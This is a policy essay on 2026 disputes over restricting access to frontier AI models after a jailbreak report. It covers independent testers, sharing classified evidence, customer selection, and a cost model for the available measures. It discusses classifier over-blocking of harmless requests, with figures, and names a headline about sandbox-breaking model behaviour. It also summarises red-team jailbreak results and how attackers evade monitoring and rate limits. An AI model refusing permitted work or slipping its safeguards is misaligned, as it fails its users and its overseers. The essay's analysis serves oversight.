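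Attacks have improved too. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes another model that refused at first but gave dangerous instructions after the team sent it thousands of automated prompts.

Experts have got past the safeguards of every model UK AISI tested, so an official learns much more from the time, skill and number of attempts they needed than from the fact that they succeeded. If specialists need several days to get past a model's safeguards, most criminals won't be able to do it, at least until someone publishes the technique. A foreign intelligence service may have specialists just as good, so the same result would be less reassuring to an official worried about military intelligence, as Lutnick was in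 June.

### The cost of blocking harmless requests

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Security researchers complained within days. Bai quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who wrote that the model refused even to read a blog post if it had anything to do with hacking, and Matt Suiche, who thought the classifiers were reacting to keywords.

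An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some support to the complaint that the safeguards were too broad, though in biology rather than computer security. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 15 on computer security, so keywords alone can't explain what Suiche saw. But 15 questions is a small sample, and a classifier that blocked 18 percent of such questions would still let all 15 through about one time in 20. Anthropic has since revised the biology classifier.

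The cyber classifier that ended the June dispute made the problem worse for programmers, though Anthropic hasn't said by how much.

Even a small increase matters. Suppose a model receives 10 million coding requests a day, and 1,000 of them are malicious.

| | Ordinary classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests blocked | 99% | 99.5% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 2% |
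| Malicious requests that get through | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 100,000 | about 200,000 |

The stricter classifier stops five more malicious requests a day but also blocks 100,000 more harmless ones. If each block wastes two minutes, users lose about 3,300 hours a day. That loss would be well worth accepting if one of the five requests would have led to a break-in at a hospital, but pointless if other public models would have answered all five anyway. The official therefore needs the comparison test as well as the block rates to judge whether the stricter classifier is worth using.

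Even with the ordinary classifier, only about one blocked request in 100 is malicious, because harmless requests are so much more common. Staff who review blocks to decide whom to ban will therefore mostly see innocent customers. Opus 4.8 can often handle the blocked requests, which reduces the harm from blocking them. But blocking still hurts defenders who need the stronger model to find a difficult flaw, and the people who use the flawed software.

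Better classifiers can reduce false positives without letting more attacks through. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, yet says its safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall, and about 60 percent fewer cyber requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, but blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more harmful requests. Outside testers could check Anthropic's claim by running the same harmful and harmless requests on both versions and comparing which ones each blocks.

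## Who checks the evidence and how secrets are shared

Anthropic and the US government both had test results in June, and neither had much reason to trust the other's. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before the launch. Each side also chose what to test, and that choice can determine the result in advance.

An access dispute needs a checker that will report the conditions of a test along with its results, even when one side would rather it didn't. A British test from late 2026 illustrates why. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told several OpenAI models to take control of the network's research section. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.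 An official who wanted to restrict the newer models could cite only those results. OpenAI could answer that AISI had switched the safeguards off, that no security team was defending the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The public knows both the results and these conditions because AISI included them in its own report.

### What a credible checker needs

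The checker needs standing access so it doesn't have to negotiate for an account while a model is offline. It needs access to the model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI pointed out, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections. The AISI result is therefore good evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do but weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from it.

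Testers also need a record of every step the model took. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Time is a bigger obstacle than computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost 168 dollars, so 20 runs would cost about 3,400 dollars. But the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a checker who ran GPT-6 Astra one attempt at a time would typically finish only one within a 72-hour consultation. The developer therefore has to let the checker run dozens of copies at once.

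Some of the checker's staff need security clearances to examine the government's intelligence. The official who decides on the restriction should not be able to dismiss the checker's staff for an unwelcome result. The checker should also be required to publish its tests once it is safe to do so, because other experts can't correct tests they haven't seen.

| What the checker needs | CAISI | UK AISI | An auditor hired by the developer |
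|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and safeguards | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, and vulnerable to US policy | Whatever the developer allows |
| Money and staff | 10 to 15 million dollars a year | Six to eight times the money, over three times the staff | Depends on the contract |
| Ability to handle secret evidence | Official remit covers unclassified tests | Works with Britain's cyber security agency | Depends on clearances |
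| Freedom from the deciding official | Part of the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Part of the government, without power to restrict models | Free of the official, but dependent on the developer |
| Publication | Stopped in June 2026 | Continues | No published duty |

### CAISI's condition

Developers give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to the Biden administration. In May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials then told it to take the announcement down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The agreements seem to still be in place. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) still listed in October those three companies as having agreed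 to reviews.

The centre has a skilled but small staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about 15 million dollars, while the Associated Press puts it at 10 million, because Transformer includes half of a loan spread over two years. The difference probably explains why Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and the Associated Press says about eight times. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly 80 to 90 million dollars.

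CAISI's remit is also too narrow for an access dispute. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the Commerce Department gave the centre the job of leading unclassified evaluations when Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. CSET describes CAISI and the national laboratories working with classified data on chemical and biological risks, so the limit isn't absolute. But CAISI would need help from an agency like the NSA to check a claim that Chinese military intelligence was about to use Fable 5.

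CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who say that the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics in the story fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. In a case like June's, officials could also press for results that justify an order they have already issued.

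Others argue that being closer to President Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The events of June give this argument some support. CAISI had tested the model days before it went offline, yet Transformer concludes that its work had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders were fighting over. Independent testing is of little use if nobody consults the tester. However, an informal reporting line doesn't oblige anyone to listen to CAISI, and it lets White House staff see and question results early, with no record of what they changed.

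The halt in publication is harder to defend. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. That was a plausible reason for a short pause, since the agencies were still deciding what to classify. But the White House said it had finished the framework on 3 August, and CAISI was still publishing nothing in November. In August, Congress began asking why publication had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

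Congress could fix some of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, and another draft bill would authorise $100 million. Neither sum alone would protect CAISI from interference. The law would probably protect it better by requiring officials to read CAISI's findings before they restrict a model and to explain any disagreement in writing.

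### What UK AISI does differently

UK AISI has no power to restrict a model and, like CAISI, depends on developers' goodwill, but more of its findings are public. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies or the government kept secret, but outsiders cannot credit it for them.

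AISI has close ties to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before AISI published them. AISI still published the findings within about two weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, published advice for companies alongside them. A tester can therefore be close to the head of government and still publish its findings. If CAISI had kept publishing, its informal reporting to the White House would be less worrying, because outsiders could see whether its conclusions had suddenly softened.

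AISI has an incentive to be polite about developers, since any of them could withdraw its access. But it publishes jailbreaks of every model it tests, which suggests that it hasn't given in to that incentive so far. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government plans to invest another 120 million pounds in the institute. The money should help with staff but can't guarantee access to American models.

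### Private evaluators and the White House accord

Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test frontier models. They have expertise and no role in government decisions, but the Associated Press points out that large AI companies can limit the testers' access and do without their evaluations. A developer that can choose its tester, define the question and end the contract has considerable influence over the findings, even if the tester reports honestly.

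The White House accord of September 2026 would bring in more outsiders. Crowell & Moring explain that its four layers of controls and audits include monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and an independent external check. Reuters reports that the external auditor, due by the end of December, is "to monitor model safety".

These auditors would answer a different question from the one in an access dispute. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A classifier can work as intended and still let through something that alarms the NSA. Anthropic said roughly this happened in June, when it described the behaviour as falling within the safety margin.

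The companies will also hire the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter audit rules could bring it business, but her question is a good one. Accountants face the same problem when a company pays for the audit of its own books. For disputes, the auditor could be drawn at random from a CAISI-approved list and send its report to both sides at the same time, so that the developer couldn't ask for changes first.

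Representative Gottheimer's objection that private testers lack clearances and capacity applies to many of these firms, but much less to the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 such centres and lists rapid response to their agency's needs among the expected benefits.

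A centre that depends on the Defense Department might not be impartial in a dispute with a company that the Pentagon has declared a supply chain risk. The NSA has the same problem because it belongs to that department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department instead, but Commerce signs the export-control letters, so the problem would remain. It would be better for two agencies to sponsor the centre jointly on a fixed multi-year budget, so that neither could quickly punish it for a result.

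Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies have their own evaluators. Private testers can do the long, broad search before release, when there is time. When a dispute over access arises, a government tester seems necessary because the developer can't dismiss it and it can see classified evidence.

### Several governments and one model

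On its face, the June letter's ban on unlicensed foreign access covered UK AISI staff, who had already tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak. Without a licence, they could not have tested the new classifier while the order was in force. Commerce could have licensed them within a day, but press accounts of the talks mention no licence.

Foreign governments were also poorly placed to represent their citizens. The reported participants in the 15 June meeting were all from Anthropic or the US government. An allied government could ask Washington for access, but it had no procedure for challenging the evidence or even seeing it.

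In September the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so either American agencies had tested it first without anyone saying so, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

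Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September news as Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. It isn't clear whether the company withheld Mythos 5.1 because of a government instruction or its own release plan.

The American request had a reasonable purpose. If a model can find flaws in federal computer systems, the government will want to fix them before another country's agency, even a friendly one, has the model. A head start of a few days would do little harm, but 30 days, the maximum in the executive order, could leave AISI with no time to test the model before the launch. The public would then lose the tests of AISI, which is better funded and still publishes, and rely on an American institute that doesn't publish.

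On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and the next day the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that the White House did not immediately respond when asked for comment. AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence that the access is real, at least for OpenAI. AISI does not seem to have published a comparable test of a restricted Anthropic model since then.

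Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The US government can withdraw this access at any time, and Britain controls no American model that it could withhold in return.

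CAISI and AISI could add a short emergency procedure to their existing memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing. When either receives a serious jailbreak report, its duty officer would call the other, and both would test the same prompts on the same version of the model. An export-control letter could exempt named testers in allied countries. Each government would still make its own decision based on the same results, and those decisions might reasonably differ, because a British hospital and the Pentagon face different attackers.

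Allied governments should also hear of a suspension before their citizens do. Even an hour's notice would let a hospital or a bank's security team switch to another model before it lost access.

### How to share evidence that is secret

Governments hold intelligence they can't publish, and developers don't want rivals to learn how their safeguards work. The jailbreak is also dangerous to share. These problems need different solutions, but people often treat them as a single reason to share nothing.

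Officials can share intelligence in an unclassified summary. Suppose they overhear foreign hackers discussing a prompt that works on Fable 5. Without revealing how they found out, they could tell Anthropic that hostile users know the technique and ask it to search its logs since 1 June. Anthropic could then look for those users' accounts and test the prompt. CSET acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could expose sources or methods, but notes that agencies and companies already exchange information about cyber threats in other settings.

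A summary can mislead because its writer decides what to leave out. The statement "Hostile users know the technique" might be based on a recording of a planned attack or on one boastful message. The developer can't tell which, so a cleared tester who doesn't work for the deciding official should read the original and confirm in writing that the summary is fair.

The developer can also get security clearances for its own staff. It has to start well in advance, because background checks can take months and many of its best engineers may be foreign citizens who don't qualify. A cleared engineer can't explain the secret to colleagues, which makes asking one of them to change the classifier difficult and possibly illegal. At least one cleared person at each company should therefore be able to make the change alone.

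Testing on the developer's premises lets government testers get results without taking away the model's weights or the details of its safeguards. According to CSET, the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, though CSET doesn't say where the tests take place. If the test questions are classified, they also need protection. Anthropic retains Fable customers' data, so the questions would end up in a company database. The testers would need a separate machine whose logs the government controls.

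Developers need some legal protection for the information they share. Chambers' *White House Issues New Executive Order as AI Advances Continue* explains that Executive Order 14409 makes early government access subject to confidentiality terms. American law also exempts trade secrets from public-records requests and punishes federal employees who leak them. Those rules protect a company from its competitors but don't necessarily stop one part of the government from passing information to another. Anthropic was suing the government in June, and its lawyers would have hesitated to give CAISI candid internal test results if the government's lawyers could use them in court. A consultation agreement should allow such material to be used only to resolve the dispute over model access, with an exception for evidence of a crime.

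Officials don't have to share the results of the executive order's classified tests with developers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who will learn the results. If Commerce restricted a model for crossing a secret threshold, the developer would be given a conclusion it could not test, as Anthropic was on 12 June. The government could keep the exact test questions secret and still tell a cleared engineer which skill the model had shown and how often.

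### When to publish

A jailbreak that still works is a good reason to delay publication temporarily. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. A safety classifier can usually be ready sooner, so the checker could publish its full results 30 days after the fix, removing the prompts if they might still work on other models. It should immediately publish the facts that wouldn't help an attacker much, including which model it tested, what the claim was and whether it could reproduce the result.

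Officials may want a longer period of secrecy. CSET accepts that a government might temporarily keep a new capability secret while it prepares a response, but warns that excessive secrecy risks mistrust and misunderstanding abroad. Any extension should therefore have an end date and a written reason from someone other than the official who restricted the model. As far as the public knows, CAISI's halt in June had neither an end date nor such a reason.

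Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's approach frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His criticism of secrecy applies most strongly to the reasons for a decision, because officials can explain why a model is offline without revealing how to misuse it.

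### Reporters with a stake in the outcome

The first evidence in June came from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors, supplies it with computing power and sells its models to cloud customers. Amazon also competes with Anthropic through its own AI models, called Nova. A suspension would hurt Amazon's investment and cloud sales, but might send some customers to Nova.

It is therefore hard to say which way Amazon's report was biased, if at all. Amazon sells the product it raised an alarm about, so it deserves some credit for acting against its own interest. Andy Jassy also told officials that he was worried about every leading model, which doesn't sound like an attempt to single out Anthropic. But officials may have trusted the report too much because it came from a partner of both sides, a point David Sacks emphasised. A partner's good reputation is little evidence of how much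 a technique adds.

Nearly everyone able to serve as a reporter or tester has a conflict of interest, so excluding people who have one would be a mistake. Burns had worked for Anthropic and Christiano for OpenAI, and a rule against hiring former employees of AI developers would leave CAISI short of experts. They should instead stay out of cases involving a former employer for a year or two.

Reporters should disclose their investments, supply contracts and competing products in the first message. Those ties matter much less once CAISI has reproduced the technique, since a prompt works equally well whoever found it, but they still matter for claims that nobody has reproduced. The five other companies that called officials before the June order remain unnamed, so the public can't tell whether any of them competes with Anthropic. The government could have withheld their names from the public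 but given them to a checker, who would have asked each company for its prompts.

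## Measures between suspension and unrestricted release

Once testers have checked a jailbreak report, an official has to decide how to respond, and a developer can take several steps short of switching the model off. One is to add a safety filter while the model stays online. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June took both of Anthropic's models offline, but *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes the fix that brought Fable 5 back as a single filter tuned to block the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic had also made several promises by then, so the filter alone might not have satisfied officials.

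### Nine measures, from lightest to heaviest

The times below are rough estimates for a hosted model.

| Measure | Risk it reduces | Time to apply | Who bears the burden | How attackers can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Repeated misuse by one account | Hours | Customers who want privacy | Open new accounts, spread the work out |
| Stricter classifier | The known technique and close variants | An hour to change a threshold, days to retrain | Programmers and defenders | Reword or split up the request |
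| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Whatever the stronger model adds | Hours, if the fallback exists | Users who need the stronger model | Find prompts the classifier misses |
| Switching off one capability | One kind of misuse | Hours with a ready switch, otherwise weeks | Users of that function | Do the missing step with another tool |
| Usage limits | Attacks that need many attempts | Hours | Heavy users | Use many accounts, or wait |
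| Identity checks | Anonymous abuse, and banned users who return | Weeks, if the developer starts from nothing | Small firms, foreigners, anyone without the right papers | Steal an identity, set up a front company |
| Trusted-partner access | Misuse by the general public | About a day with a ready list | Everyone who is not on the list | Hack or bribe someone at a partner |
| Delay of wider release | Public misuse of a new model | At once | The developer and waiting customers | Use another model |
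| Suspension with an expiry date | All misuse through the developer's service | Hours | Every user | Use another model |

An official can combine these measures or apply them to only part of a service, much as the FDA can forbid a high dose in a drug trial but allow a lower one.

Monitoring doesn't stop an attacker's first attempt, but it disturbs other users very little. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that suspicious activity can trigger a review of an account's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security engineer who asks similar questions. Staff can only review data the company has stored, so Anthropic requires customers who want looser cyber safeguards to let it keep their data. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI can also pause an answer while a larger model reads the conversation, so a harmless user gets the answer after a delay.

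A developer can spare most users a stricter classifier by applying it only to some accounts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. An attacker who steals a lower-risk customer's login would avoid these additional refusals.

Sending requests to a weaker model is especially useful when the two sides disagree about capability gain. Since July, Opus 4.8 has answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so someone whose attempt at Amazon's technique is blocked gets only Opus 4.8's answer. This removes whatever extra danger Fable 5 posed, which was very little if Anthropic was right that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, and more if officials were right that Fable 5 was better at finding them. The two sides could have agreed on this measure on 12 June without settling who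 was right, provided the classifier could recognise the requests. The mechanism seems to have existed already, because an Anthropic manager told Axios at the launch that some legitimate security work might go to another model (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)).

A developer can switch off a capability by stopping the model from running code, or by giving users the model's results without letting them talk to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the second approach. The Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 in the background to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. But an attacker could also use a list of flaws to choose targets, so the product is only safe if customers scan their own code, and the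 announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic checks this. Anthropic launched the option ten weeks after Mythos 5 came out, so officials can't expect a developer to build something similar very quickly.

Usage limits and identity checks work best together. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 requests. With a limit of 50 security-related requests a day, one account would need 20 days, which gives staff time to notice. Someone with 20 accounts would need only one day, unless identity checks made it hard to open that many. The same limit would hinder a company that checks all its software every night.

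Developers already run identity checks for some users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of vetted access since 6 October, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Glasswing members will move to the Specialized Access level. The programme isn't open to people on the free plan. An identity check establishes who opened an account but not who is using it.

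Trusted-partner access gets riskier as the number of partners grows. If each partner has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent with 20 partners (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 63 percent with 100. Outsiders can also get access immediately, even when there are few partners. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

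Delaying a release is less disruptive than taking away a tool that people already depend on, but the delay is only useful if someone spends the time testing. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview to have outside experts keep attacking the model and to learn which harmless requests its safeguards blocked.

Suspension is the only measure that stops every variant of a jailbreak, including those nobody has found, but it is also the most disruptive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries in June, although Fortune (2026) notes that customers could still use Anthropic's less powerful models.

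### Why an order about foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone

As written, the June order was a partial measure because it did not restrict American users. Anthropic says it switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

An online company usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and internet address. The internet address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise, but it doesn't show citizenship, so the company can't use it to tell a French engineer in Boston from an American one. Business customers are even harder to check, since one account may serve thousands of employees, or an app whose users Anthropic never deals with. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that many customers share the same cloud service,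 which made it impractical to enforce the rule selectively.

Anthropic also could not safely rely on a filter that was mostly right. If the service had 50 million foreign users and a filter caught 99 percent of them, the other 500,000 would still have had access, and the company could have faced criminal penalties. The filter would also have been worst at catching the people Lutnick's letter warned about, because a military intelligence service could easily forge an American identity, which a tourist is unlikely to do to use a chatbot.

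Commerce avoided the problem two weeks later, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to identify its approved customers, which it could do from its contracts. Anthropic could also have complied within hours with an order to block connections from certain countries, though users could have evaded the block by faking their location.

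A partial order works only if the developer can carry it out. Otherwise, an official who orders a limited restriction may cause a total one. Developers should build the necessary access controls before a dispute and test them regularly. In a simple test, the developer could limit a copy of its service to verified organisations, time the change and check whether a blocked account can still get in. Cloud hosts would also have to take part.

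The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would be a poor investment for a public chatbot. The company would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, which would attract thieves, and officials might exclude foreigners more readily once it was easy to do so. Controls that restrict access by organisation or by type of request would be more useful and would need far less personal data.

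### Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra

The US government and the developers limited access to three powerful models in the summer of 2026, each in a different way.

Mythos 5 became available again on 26 June to more than 100 organisations. Nairametrics, citing Reuters, reports that they included many Fortune 500 companies, and Anthropic described them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Everyone else had to wait for indirect access through products such as Claude Security.

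On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the process as OpenAI sharing names and the government giving feedback. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it had not expected officials to approve each customer. The company began expanding the preview to other countries shortly before the public launch on 9 July (Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*).

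The GPT-5.6 restriction was broader than the stated concern seems to justify. It covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public. The government may have worried that the cheaper models were also better at hacking, since OpenAI reports that all three improved on one hacking test when they had more time to reason. Even so, officials could have asked for test results on each model and let OpenAI release the weaker ones first.

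OpenAI restricted particular functions of Astra. It told Axios on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra reached that level. In its tests, experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser, and it found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below this threshold because Sol found bugs in two browsers but did not build a complete attack by itself.

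OpenAI released Astra to ordinary customers in early September but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government, companies in OpenAI's existing trusted-access programme and people who protect critical infrastructure, but the company would not name the organisations. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

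This seems a better pattern than the GPT-5.6 preview, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't have to wait for a dispute about hacking to end. But it depends heavily on the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the model's own refusals, not requests blocked by classifiers. OpenAI also warns that the extra checks may interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

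### The dispute over who chooses the customers

Until June, developers decided who got their most powerful models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos, according to Axios. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies got access (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Quartz (2026), also relying on CNBC, writes that the Gold Eagle programme would have authority over the partner lists. The programme's published task is to handle software flaws, which doesn't include approving customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House calls participation voluntary.

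OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said, "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded." Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that the administration was deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan fear that officials could favour some companies and punish others without published criteria or a way to appeal.

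Selection is also worth a lot of money. A bank that gets a new model two weeks before its rivals can find and fix its own flaws first. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls a place on the trusted-partner list possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, so companies have a strong reason to lobby for one. Altman has a commercial interest too, because OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as an important source of income.

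The security case for government involvement is that officials know things the developer doesn't. They may have intelligence that an applicant is a front for a hostile state, or that hackers are already inside its network. They can also notice when a customer rejected by Anthropic applies to OpenAI. A developer that decides alone who gets access is tempted to put its biggest customers ahead of a small water company that needs the model more. The early leak of Mythos makes it harder to argue that companies can manage access by themselves.

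These arguments support a right for officials to object to particular customers, but they are a much weaker case for letting officials choose the whole list. In the spring, the White House opposed expanding access to Mythos to 70 more companies, partly on security grounds, but The Next Web reports that it also feared Anthropic would not have enough computing power left for the government. A government may reasonably want to reserve capacity for its own defence, but it should negotiate that in a contract, because it has nothing to do with whether the companies are safe.

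A fairer arrangement would have the government publish what a partner has to show, such as good network security and a real defensive need. The developer would choose the customers and send officials their names. Officials would have, say, two working days to object to any customer, with a written reason that a reviewer with a security clearance could check. The model's exact weaknesses could stay secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". A published standard would at least address his objection to secrecy.

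### A rule for choosing the measure

An official can compare measures by estimating the harm that attackers would still do under each one, then adding the harm the measure does to users:

expected cost per day = p × H × (1 − s) + c

Here p is the chance that the finding is real, and H is the damage attackers would do each day if it is real, beyond what they could already do with other tools. The measure prevents a share s of that damage and causes users a loss of c per day. The official multiplies the result by the number of days until a fix is ready and looks for the measure with the lowest total.

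The following two cases are invented. In the narrow case, testers see a 30 percent chance that a technique adds anything. If it does, it would cause $4 million of damage a day, so p × H is $1.2 million. In the universal case, attackers are already using a jailbreak that unlocks all kinds of hacking. The testers are 95 percent sure of it and expect $200 million of damage a day if they are right, so p × H is $190 million. All costs below are in millions of dollars per day.

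| Measure | Cost to users | Damage prevented, narrow case | Expected cost, narrow case | Damage prevented, universal case | Expected cost, universal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 1.2 | 0% | 190 |
| Closer monitoring | 0.05 | 20% | 1.0 | 20% | 152 |
| Stricter classifier and weaker model | 0.5 | 90% | 0.6 | 30% | 134 |
| Switching off code execution | 2 | 95% | 2.1 | 60% | 78 |
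| Trusted partners only | 12 | 98% | 12.0 | 98% | 15.8 |
| Full suspension | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% | 20 |

In the narrow case, the stricter classifier is the cheapest option. If the fix takes five days, the classifier costs about 3 million dollars in total, compared with 100 million for a suspension.

In the universal case, the classifier does little because the jailbreak gets past it. Trusted-partner access has the lowest daily cost, but if it takes a day to set up and the official waits for it, attackers do 190 million dollars of damage on the first day. The official does better to suspend the model immediately and let vetted partners back in on the second day. Over a ten-day repair, that costs about 162 million dollars (20 + 9 × 15.8), against 200 million for ten days of suspension. If the patch were ready within a day, setting up partner access would be pointless.

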